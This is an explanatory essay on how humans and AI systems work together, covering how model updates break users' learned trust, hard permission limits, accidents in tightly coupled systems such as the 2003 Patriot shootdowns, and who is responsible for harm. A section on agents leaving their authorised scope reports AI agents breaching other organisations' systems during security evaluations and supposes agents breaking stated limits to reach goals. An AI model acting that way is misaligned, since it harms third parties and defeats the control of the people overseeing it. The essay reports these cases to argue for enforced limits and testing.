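A machine that learns from examples is most dependable in conditions that resemble those examples. Suppose engineers trained the hospital's delivery robot in corridors with dull floors, and the hospital then polishes one of the floors. The robot may mistake the reflection of a ceiling light for an obstacle and stop. The nurse sees only a cleaner floor, so she has no reason to expect the robot to stop there.

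Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) adopts a definition of AI as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system that adapts on incomplete information is rarely fully predictable, and people want such systems largely for situations that nobody can fully describe in advance.

Instructions are incomplete too, and the machine's training determines how it fills the gaps. Wood gives the example of two Labradors told to fetch something. Both obey, but the one trained for hunting bolts straight for it, while the one trained to guide a blind person first makes sure its owner is safe.

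Versions of a language model can also differ. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave several versions of Anthropic's Claude the same programming requests. When a request for a structured record left out some of the data, one version produced the record anyway and three others returned an empty one. Either response is defensible, but a program written to handle one may fail when it gets the other.

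### Different results from the same request

Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how large a part chance plays. A temperature of zero should remove the chance, but *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on reproducing agents' failures, notes that the output still isn't exactly repeatable. Agents add more variation, because their tools may read information that has changed since the last run and a retry can alter the number of steps.

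Small differences add up over a long task. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of going the same way as before, the agent repeats its whole path only about 60% of the time (0.99^50).

This doesn't always matter, because different paths can lead to equally good results. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had each of five Gemini models grade the same search results three times, and the share of grades that matched human ones hardly changed between runs. But someone who has to find out why an agent made a mistake needs to know the path it took. *Chronicle* proposes recording each call to a model or tool, so that engineers can replay a failure and run corrected code at chosen points.

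Variation also makes a short test less informative. Chishti and colleagues ran each request three to five times and found that, for some requests, the response passed every check in one run and failed in another. A fault that appears in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of not appearing in five runs.

### Bansal's experiment on updates

Developers have long judged an update mainly by whether it makes a system more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argued in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) that this ignores what users have learned about the old version. They imagined a doctor who works for a year with a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting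 it.

Their compatibility score measures how much of the old version's success an update preserves:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose a new model replaces one that was right on 80 of 100 cases. The new model is right on 88, but it fails on 6 of the 80 that the old one got right. It has kept 74 of the old successes and added 14, so its compatibility is 74/80, or 92.5%. If the user had learned exactly which 80 cases to accept, her trust is now misplaced on only those 6. She will also keep doing the 14 newly solved cases herself, which wastes time but causes no errors.

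A score of 92.5% is only about 4.5 points higher than we would expect if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. The new version gets 88% of all cases right, so it would then also get about 88% of the cases the old version got right.

To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to play a game with an AI called Marvin, which labelled each object on the screen as defective or not. The correct answers were random, so the workers couldn't learn to do the task themselves, but they could learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. Workers who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could instead have the game compute the correct answer, which earned them nothing.

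Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its answers also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers could make money only by learning when to trust it. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update introduced no new kinds of mistake (Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example). For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right.

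The compatible update improved the team's results, but the incompatible one left workers worse off than those who got no update. Although Marvin had become more accurate, the workers had to learn its mistakes again.

With the same payments, the user in the 100-case example earns $3.20 before the update by accepting the 80 correct answers. If she keeps accepting the same 80 after the update, she gains $2.96 on 74 of them and loses $0.96 on the other 6, which leaves $2.00. Once she has learned the new pattern, she can earn $3.52, so whether the update leaves her better off depends on how quickly she learns it.

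Marvin's mistakes followed a simple, visible rule, and workers found out after every object whether they had been right. Doctors rarely have either advantage. They may have a vaguer idea of the old system's weaknesses, so an update would invalidate less of what they know, but they may also take much longer to notice new weaknesses.

Bansal and colleagues then trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger models were better overall, but their compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. Most product updates probably involve a smaller change than that. The researchers could raise compatibility by adding a penalty to the training objective:

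total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ increases the penalty for new errors. Up to a point, this preserved more of the old successes with little loss of overall performance, but beyond that, preserving more of them meant losing more overall performance.

### Updates to language models and agents

Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured the share of correct answers lost in each of five updates (100% minus the compatibility score). The table gives the smallest and largest of these losses.

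| Task | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 10.1% | 14.0% |

Overall accuracy rose in 24 of these 25 comparisons. In the worst case, an updated Mistral model failed 248 of the 449 mathematics questions that the previous version had answered correctly, yet accuracy still rose by 1.8 percentage points.

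Some of the lost answers to multiple-choice questions were probably lucky guesses, because the losses were concentrated among answers the old version had given with low confidence. This pattern was weaker for programming. The models were small and released between 2023 and 2025, and larger models may lose fewer answers.

Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that would identify the lost cases in advance, but none worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This produced a clear gain in only one of three trials, where it was 1.8 percentage points. The benefit was limited because the old version gets some of those requests wrong that the new one would have got right.

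Newer commercial models also have this problem, and whether an update helps can depend on the user's instructions. Yu and colleagues asked successive models to grade how relevant passages were to a search query. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with human graders on one set of passages fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. Where newer models lost correct grades, the reasons included reading the criteria too strictly and matching keywords superficially, so a new version could interpret the same instructions differently.

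Users don't always know when a model has been updated. Chishti and colleagues cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without edits dropped from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, although the version name stayed the same. In their own test, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one check the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the model, but with so few runs, ordinary variation could also explain the result.

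Some operators replace the model inside an agent but keep its role description, memories and rules, expecting it to remain the same agent. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested this with three models from different developers. They gave each model the same instructions and the same invented memories of resisting pressure to cut corners, then pressed it to break rules in 12 regulated fields. Beforehand, all three models' answers had indicated full compliance. Their decisions under pressure differed, but significantly only for some pairs of models. Operators therefore learn little by asking a new model whether it will follow the rules, and have to test how it behaves.

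### Partners that change each other

People adjust to a machine as they use it. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, examined how users form habits with one model and found signs that a new model can prompt them to explore again. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that users experience a release as a change to a familiar system, and that this change affects their trust in it. The study recommends keeping older models available during the transition where possible.

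The two partners can also adjust to each other. Suppose the accountant's agent stores her corrections. After a few months she writes "the usual" for a supplier who always rounds invoices, and the agent handles the invoices correctly. If she goes on leave, the agent may do badly with a colleague who doesn't know the shorthand. If the agent loses the corrections, it can no longer interpret "the usual". Testing either partner alone would miss both problems.

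Even people's beliefs about a partner can change how well the team performs. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams that included a supposed AI, secretly controlled by a human expert. The teams with the supposed AI did significantly worse overall, though not on easy tasks, and the all-human teams gained more from practice. Testing the "AI" alone would not have revealed this, because the test would have measured a human expert. The expert may have acted somewhat differently when posing as an AI, so the teammates' beliefs may not explain the whole gap.

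### Agents that left their authorised scope

Unpredictability is most serious when a machine goes beyond what anyone has allowed it to do. In 2026, developers found that some of their own agents had done this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers similar breaches during misconfigured evaluations. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

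Delegation by intent depends on the agent keeping to its limits when nobody is watching. A more capable agent can find more ways to reach the leader's goal, including some that the leader never thought to forbid. It may also break a stated limit that stands in the way of the goal. Clearer orders help to rule out unwanted methods, but they don't necessarily stop an agent from breaking a limit it was given.

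How reliable an agent has to be also depends on how often it works. A commander who sends out one vehicle a week might accept the risk if it stays within its limits in 99.9% of tasks, but a company that gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day should expect about one breach a day at the same rate.

These cases don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because security evaluations put agents in unusual situations. They don't show that an accountant's agent will probably contact suppliers against her orders, but a written prohibition doesn't guarantee that it won't.

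### People as handlers

Wood suggests that people who work with opaque machines in fields such as medicine and war should think of themselves as handlers, like the soldiers who work with military dogs. A handler can't see inside a dog's mind and knows that the dog may disobey. Wood prefers this comparison to the centaur, because picturing the person and machine as a single body obscures the machine's ability to act independently.

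The handler learns when the machine tends to fail and what it does beforehand. Wood thinks this comes from familiarity more than technical explanation, much as an experienced tank commander can sense that something is wrong with the vehicle. The pair would work together through every stage:

- During training, the handler learns what data the developers use, watches the machine's mistakes and sees how the developers correct them. The handler also tries to trick or break it.
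- In use, the handler judges whether the conditions suit the machine, and stops it if they don't.
- Afterwards, the handler helps technicians work out what went wrong and has some say in any retraining.

A nurse could do much of this during the delivery robot's trials by leaving a bed across the corridor, holding a door half open or walking beside the robot with a trolley. She might learn that it slows down twice before it gets stuck, which would later give her time to send it another way.

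Deliberately provoking failures is the best part of the proposal, because ordinary use may show a person very few of them. The proposal's reliance on "gut feelings" is weaker. Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes in a footnote that this trust may not make them better at predicting behaviour. Familiarity could therefore raise a handler's trust in a machine without making that trust more accurate. An organisation could test this by having handlers predict, before each trial, whether the machine will succeed, and comparing their accuracy with that of people who have only read the machine's test results.

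Wood describes several ways in which the analogy between machines and dogs fails. A dog may make a mistake because it is frightened, while a machine may make one because of bad data, a programming error or enemy interference, so a handler has to watch for different signs. A machine's mistake may also come from a defect that every copy shares, whereas a dog's is usually specific to one situation.

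Soldiers can also become attached to their machines, which is a problem because armies want the machines to be expendable. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. One proposed solution is to pair the handler with a program that the army can load into replaceable vehicles. The handler would keep a familiar partner and could still sacrifice the vehicle.

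Updates are a more basic problem for the analogy. A dog changes gradually as it learns and ages, but a developer can replace a model in an evening. The handler's knowledge of the old model's weaknesses may then be misleading, as it was for the workers who had learned Marvin's mistakes. A say in retraining helps only if the handler's organisation controls the model, but the accountant rents hers from a provider with many other customers.

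### Limiting what the machine can do

An organisation can limit what a machine is able to do instead of predicting what it will do. Designers identify the worst action the machine could take, then remove permissions until the organisation could tolerate the result. The lock on the delivery robot's drawer, for example, protects the medicine whichever route the robot takes.

The limit has to be outside the machine's control. The accountant's role sheet lets her agent accept discrepancies of up to $2,000 in total. If the accounting software blocks anything beyond that total, the limit holds even after the agent is updated. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, she is still relying on her prediction that the agent will follow them.

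Organisations can also keep a new version out of use until they have tested it. Chishti and colleagues propose written requirements for each kind of risk, with a gate that blocks any update that fails them. For a programming assistant, the gate might require more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, and no security violations. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that operators of industrial plants keep the model version fixed, replay recorded faults at every update and keep a documented fallback. A separate validator would judge the model's answers, because a differently worded answer may be just as safe.

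*Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further and proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes validation again. This is sensible for an agent that controls a chemical process, if people can run the process in the meantime. For an agent that drafts meeting notes, the interruption would probably do more harm than the mistakes it prevented.

Relying on a machine because it passed a gate is still a prediction, because it assumes that future cases will resemble the tests. Permissions don't depend on that assumption, but designers have to anticipate harmful actions and set the limits correctly. The wrongly configured evaluations of 2026 show that even a leading developer can get this wrong. A machine can also do harm within its limits. For example, the cap on discrepancies won't stop the agent from matching a payment to the wrong supplier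 if the amounts are the same. Limits that are too tight remove the benefit of delegating, as a fixed route would have done in the casualty evacuation.

Dog handlers use a leash and muzzle where a bite would be unacceptable, and rely on their knowledge of the dog to decide when to take them off. For machines, hard limits protect against irreversible harm better than a handler's judgement does, because they work even when that judgement is out of date. Within those limits, experience with the machine helps the handler decide which jobs to give it and when to check its work.

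Suppose the accountant's provider announces a new version of her agent. She withdraws its permission to record matches and has it redo the 60 decisions she checked last month, of which the old version got 57 right. If the new version gets all 57 right, it might still get wrong up to about 5% of the decisions the old version would get right, so she should go on checking a sample. If it gets only 54 right, its compatibility is 94.7%, and she should look at the other three. If all three are in a foreign currency, she can handle those invoices herself until the provider corrects the fault. If the three have nothing in common, she doesn't know which invoices to watch and has to check more of them.

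## How failures spread through a closely connected team

The accountant's extra checks help only if she finds a mistake before someone acts on it. Suppose her company connects the agent directly to a payment program. A wrong match can then become a wrong payment and distort the cash forecast before she opens the file. The agent is as accurate as before, but more work depends on its output and less time passes between steps.

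Adding a partner, even a very capable one, adds connections. Three partners form three pairs and six form 15, and any pair that exchanges information can lose or misread a message. An organisation with a fast partner may also be tempted to give up slack, the spare time, stock or staff that lets people stop a fault. If a delivery robot reliably brings medicine within ten minutes, a hospital ward may stop keeping a spare dose. That saves money on most days, but a stuck lift can then leave a patient without medicine.

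Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Extending the spacecraft's legs during descent produced spurious signals. The software was designed to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown, so it shut down the engines too early. The designers hadn't considered how extending the legs would affect the software.

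### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), first published in 1984, identifies two dangerous properties of systems. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. Tight coupling is a connection between parts that leaves little time or slack to stop a fault in one from reaching the next. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will inevitably have accidents, and that nobody should build them where an accident would be catastrophic.

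Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, explains why better management may not solve the problem. A tightly coupled system needs central authority, because a small mishap can grow quickly. If the system is also complex, decisions need to be made by people on the spot who understand it, and an organisation can't fully satisfy both demands. In 1979, for example, data from a training tape entered US missile-warning computers at the same time as a brief circuit failure, and the United States began retaliation measures against a nonexistent Soviet attack.

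Researchers who study high-reliability organisations disagree that such accidents are inevitable. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few disasters. They attributed this record to a shared commitment to safety, learning from near misses, backups, and authority that can move to the people closest to a problem. For example, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

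Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations are safe largely because they are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. The carriers were on peacetime exercises and could delay or divert aircraft. The sailor has authority to make only one simple decision, in the safer direction. Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, the use of backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling.

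This middle position is the most useful for designing a team. Its weakness is that coupling has no agreed measure, so a defender of Perrow can always call a safe organisation loosely coupled after the fact. But a designer can still ask how long a particular fault takes to reach the next part, and whether anyone could stop it in that time.

### Five links and a backup

Suppose a robot's report passes through five links on its way to the search leader: a sensor, the robot's computer, a radio, a relay and a screen. Each link is available 98% of the time, and they fail independently. The report gets through only if all five work:

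0.98^5 ≈ 0.904

The route therefore fails about 9.6% of the time, although no single link fails more than 2% of the time.

A second, equally good and fully independent route reduces the chance of losing both to 0.096², or about 0.9%. But backups often share a weakness. If p is the chance that one route fails, and β is the share of those failures whose cause disables both routes, then:

chance of losing both ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

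If a tenth of failures share a cause, this gives 0.0096 + 0.0075, or about 1.7%.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two routes both fail | Three routes all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| All | 9.6% | 9.6% |

If a tenth of failures affect all routes at once, even a hundred routes would fail together about 1% of the time. Money is then better spent on removing the common cause than on adding another route. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off three newly installed oil plugs. The engines were backups for one another, but all had undergone the same faulty maintenance. A backup can even cause an accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant,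 and part of the core melted.

A human backup has the same problem if she relies on the machine's sensors or data. Suppose a search robot passes 100 survivors and misses 10 of them, and an operator who reviews its pictures misses 10% of the people they show. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only one survivor. But if the robot missed five of its ten because dust covered the lens, the operator can't see those five either, and together they miss five or six. A second operator looking at the same pictures would hardly help, but a search dog could, because it finds people by smell.

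A human backup therefore needs her own source of information. Because of automation bias, she also needs a chance to form a view before seeing the machine's answer.

### Analysing two loops before anyone builds the system

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method designers can use to look for some of these weaknesses on paper. "Left shifting" means moving tests and analysis to an earlier stage of a project.

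The method treats each partner's work as a repeating loop of four steps: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. In 2022, LaMonica and colleagues had already paired a human loop with a machine loop in what they called an OODA² diagram. The two loops may run at very different speeds. If software revises a recommendation every five seconds and a person needs 20 seconds to check one, the software may have replaced it four times before she accepts it.

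Larwood and colleagues add a procedure for finding what can go wrong between the loops:

1. Draw the work as a diagram with a separate lane for each partner.
2. Mark each exchange, where one partner's action becomes something the other observes.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each exchange.
4. Restate those failures in terms of the particular job.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects on the whole system.

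In the third step, analysts ask whether the person in an exchange will use the machine's output as its designers intended, or will misuse, abuse or ignore it. They also ask about six properties on the machine side.

| Property | Question about the machine |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is it to produce an acceptable answer? |
| Bias | Do its unacceptable answers follow a pattern? |
| Variability | Does it respond the same way each time to the same input? |
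| Stability | Does a small change in the input greatly change the answer? |
| Uncertainty | Does it allow for doubtful inputs and report how sure it is? |
| Robustness | Does it get worse only gradually near the edge of its intended conditions? |

The worked example is set at a fictional airport where software helps air traffic controllers schedule the runway. It draws on a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land it sooner. In the fictional version, an aircraft requests an unplanned landing. The controller and the software each work out its place in the landing sequence, and the controller then chooses between her plan and the software's.

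Larwood and colleagues focus on the moment the software shows the controller its recommended sequence. The sequence might keep changing, make no sense to her or take too long to understand. They find that this may happen because the data are at the edge of what the software was designed to handle, or because small changes in the data reshuffle the whole sequence. They also find that after several bad experiences, the controller might ignore the software even when it is right, or do the opposite and accept sequences she doesn't understand.

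A system's design can dampen or amplify a failure as it spreads. Designers could reduce the constant reshuffling with hysteresis, which requires a larger change before the output switches. For example, the software might replace the displayed sequence only if a new one saved at least two minutes. The disruption could grow if the software instead fed each revision into another unstable program, such as one that assigns gates. Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning or a safety margin for data at the edge of the intended conditions, though they concede that the edge can be hard to detect. Managers could also watch for controllers who accept or reject unusually many recommendations.

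The tracing step is the most valuable, because a plain list of faults would not connect unstable software with a controller who has stopped reading it. But the case is invented and covers only part of one activity, and Larwood and colleagues don't test whether their method finds more faults than existing methods do. The method also examines one exchange at a time, whereas a power failure can disrupt ten at once, so analysts would also need to ask what else the same cause would disable.

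### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery queried the aircraft through identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft reply automatically to a signal, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, identifies several faults that combined in that minute.

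The classification rules were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent happened to fit them. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on Iraq's known weapons.

The Tornado's IFF had also failed, most likely from a power loss that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The crew had set the switches correctly and had no reason to use the procedures for flying without IFF. The battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would have made no difference if the Tornado's whole IFF system had lost power.

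The battery had poor communications because its main equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. The inquiry thought the weak connection might also explain the missing codes, which would mean that the late shipment weakened two seemingly independent safeguards, the airspace picture and the codes.

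Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats more than on spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, says American investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the incident had no single cause.

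The way the Army operated Patriot made such mistakes more likely. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a personal account by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the 1970s, describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to confuse.

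A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack rather than the war Patriot crews were fighting. The crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook only one in 20,000 of those flights for a missile would still produce about two false targets.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that Patriot couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer meant only to prepare, but under the new precaution the batteries were still in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready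 caused a launch. The interceptor searched for a missile that didn't exist, then hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The official account is different. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a summary by US Central Command, which said that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the summary, two batteries and the centre had each mistaken the jet for a missile, and their matching reports had made them "increasingly confident". The summary doesn't explain why all three made the same mistake. Hawley later led the Army's work on operator vigilance, but he was also a long-standing critic of the automatic mode. On either account, the operators had less independent evidence than they thought, and if interference misled all three, their agreement added almost no evidence that the target was a missile.

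The incidents support parts of each theory of accidents. Several small faults combined faster than people could understand them, as Perrow would expect. A high-reliability researcher could reply that the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War. Ding blames decisions made much earlier, when contractors and procurement officials designed the software with too little input from operators.

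The claim that such accidents are unforeseeable is the least convincing. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of events, but people already knew about the problems that contributed to it. IFF had performed poorly in many exercises, and Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. He recalls a senior member of the Army's investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

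Immediately after the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but created another risk, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. Patriot had successfully engaged eight such missiles, and probably a ninth. Iraq fired no more of them after the ban.

Similar weaknesses were present on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody died. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data network connecting ships and jets had regular outages and that IFF faults had gone largely unaddressed for weeks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the radar aircraft overhead also had problems,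 so three possible sources of confirmation were unreliable at once. The Navy also blamed a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" on the ship, meaning people didn't challenge the decision strongly enough.

### Lost links, shared suppliers and teams of agents

When a radio link fails, the search leader can no longer control the robot or know what it is doing. She may not notice at first, because silence can also mean that the robot has nothing to report. A short signal from the robot every minute would remove the doubt. After two missed signals, both sides could follow an agreed plan in which the robot returns to the last place where the radio worked and the leader keeps people off that route. The plan fails if only one of them detects that the link is down, so the robot also needs regular signals from her.

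When users depend on one supplier, a fault can spread to all of them, and they may be unable to correct it. Ding describes an earlier Patriot failure, at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991, when a missile hit a US barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The software's timing became less accurate the longer it ran, so the system tracked missiles less precisely. The crews depended on technical specialists to fix the software. The specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they wrongly assumed crews wouldn't run the computer for so long without restarting it.

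Products from different suppliers can fail together if they share a component. Suppose the accountant's company keeps a backup agent from a different firm. If both agents run on the same language model, an outage at the model's developer stops both of them. A bad update to the model is worse, because both agents keep working and may make the same new mistake. The company should ask which model, data and computing service each product uses.

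Agents that check one another have the same weakness. If three agents each make mistakes independently in 10% of cases, their majority vote on a yes-or-no question is wrong in only 2.8%. If about half of their mistakes come from a shared fault, the vote is wrong in nearly 6% of cases, often unanimously. The Patriot operators faced this problem when they took matching reports as confirmation.

Larger teams can also fail through decisions that are each sensible on their own. Dulac and colleagues cite an analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry accident, in which the people responsible for ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers and schedules didn't know how their decisions affected one another. Software agents could fail in the same way within minutes. One agent might cut a hospital's stock to save money while another moves its orders to a cheaper, slower supplier. Each meets its goal, but the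 pharmacy runs out of medicine. Checking each agent's work separately wouldn't reveal the problem, so someone has to be responsible for the combined result.

### Fewer people to fall back on

When headquarters cut staff by giving routine work to software, they lose some of the people who could do that work if the software failed. Suppose a planning section needs at least two officers to plan by hand, and each officer is unavailable 5% of the time. A section of four will have too few officers about 0.05% of the time, while a section of two will have too few almost 10% of the time. Nobody notices the shortage while the software works, because one officer can manage with its help.

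An enemy can also exploit a small staff without attacking its software. War on the Rocks points out that decoy formations and false signals could corrupt the data, and that a headquarters with too few analysts would then efficiently process false information. Extra officers help against this only if some have other sources, such as reports from troops who can see the area.

### Slack, independent checks and practice

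Loosening the coupling is often better than adding a backup. The accountant's company could hold all payments until the next morning, giving her time to find a wrong match, whatever its cause, though suppliers would wait a few hours longer. A Patriot crew under missile attack can't delay so easily, so the slack has to come from elsewhere, such as the safe return corridors for friendly aircraft that the Defense Science Board recommended.

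Checks for faults work best before anyone depends on the part. After the Tornado's loss, the commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended testing every aircraft's IFF with an outside authority after take-off, and changing the cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure. Both measures would alert a crew to the fault while they could still use the procedures for it. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends checking even earlier, through certification before the military awards a contract, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. Certification at that stage would catch design faults, but not a late shipment or missing codes.

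A fallback depends on people having the equipment, recent practice and enough time to take over. Because practising takes time away from other work, an organisation can start by practising for the failures that would do the most harm and leave the least time to respond.

Testing also has to cover the whole team, because tests of separate parts can't reveal a fault that arises between them. Testers should switch off a link, feed in bad data or remove a key person without warning, in a setting where nobody can get hurt. They should also combine failures, since the Tornado's broken IFF might have been harmless if the battery had known which aircraft were nearby. But a test helps only if someone has the authority and money to act on the results. The Defense Science Board's task force was "puzzled" that years of poor IFF results in exercises had never led to a lasting repair.

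The hospital could run such a test with a dummy patient. Staff disconnect the delivery robot from the network, and a doctor halves the dose. The nurse knows that the robot may be carrying an old prescription, so she checks the ward's emergency printout. If the printer gets its data through the same network, the printout shows the old dose too. The hospital would then know that one network failure can leave both the robot and its backup out of date, and that the nurse needs another way to confirm the dose, such as calling the doctor.

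## Who answers for what the team does

Suppose the hospital never runs that test. A doctor halves a dose, the network fails, and the robot's screen and the ward's printout both still show the old figure. The nurse compares them, sees that they match, and gives the patient twice what the doctor ordered. "Who is responsible?" can then mean four things, and the answers may differ.

| Sense | Question | In this case | Can a machine have it? |
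|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Whose job was it to make sure the dose was right? | The nurse, and whoever chose the backup | It can do the task, but a person has to answer for it |
| Cause | What brought the harm about? | The network fault, the screen, the printout and the nurse's action | Yes |
| Blame | Who did wrong? | Perhaps a manager who knew about the shared network, perhaps nobody | No, at least not present machines |
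| Liability | Who has to pay or face a penalty? | Probably the hospital | Only if the law made it a legal person |

An organisation can give a machine a task but not the duty that goes with it. A robot can't explain itself to a patient's family or decide to be more careful, so a person has to answer for whether the screen shows the current dose. A draft passage before negotiators at the United Nations weapons talks in March 2026 similarly recognised that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed it in *Box V* (2026).

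On the usual view, someone deserves blame only if they could have understood the reasons against what they did, so a machine can cause harm but can't deserve blame for it. Switching off a robot that has harmed a patient might protect the next patient without punishing anyone.

Liability is more flexible because legislators decide who bears it. Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes, and in many countries the keeper of a dangerous animal has to pay for injuries it causes, even if the keeper was careful. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for the most advanced robots, but the EU never adopted one. A robot owns nothing, so even with legal status, someone else would have to fund the compensation.

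Wood argues that treating people as a machine's handlers, like the handlers of dogs, makes their responsibility for it clear and traceable. The comparison helps to settle who should pay for harm but not who is to blame, because a handler may owe compensation for a bite she couldn't have foreseen.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

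1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for harm that results from this learning.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
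5. So for some harms, nobody can fairly be responsible.

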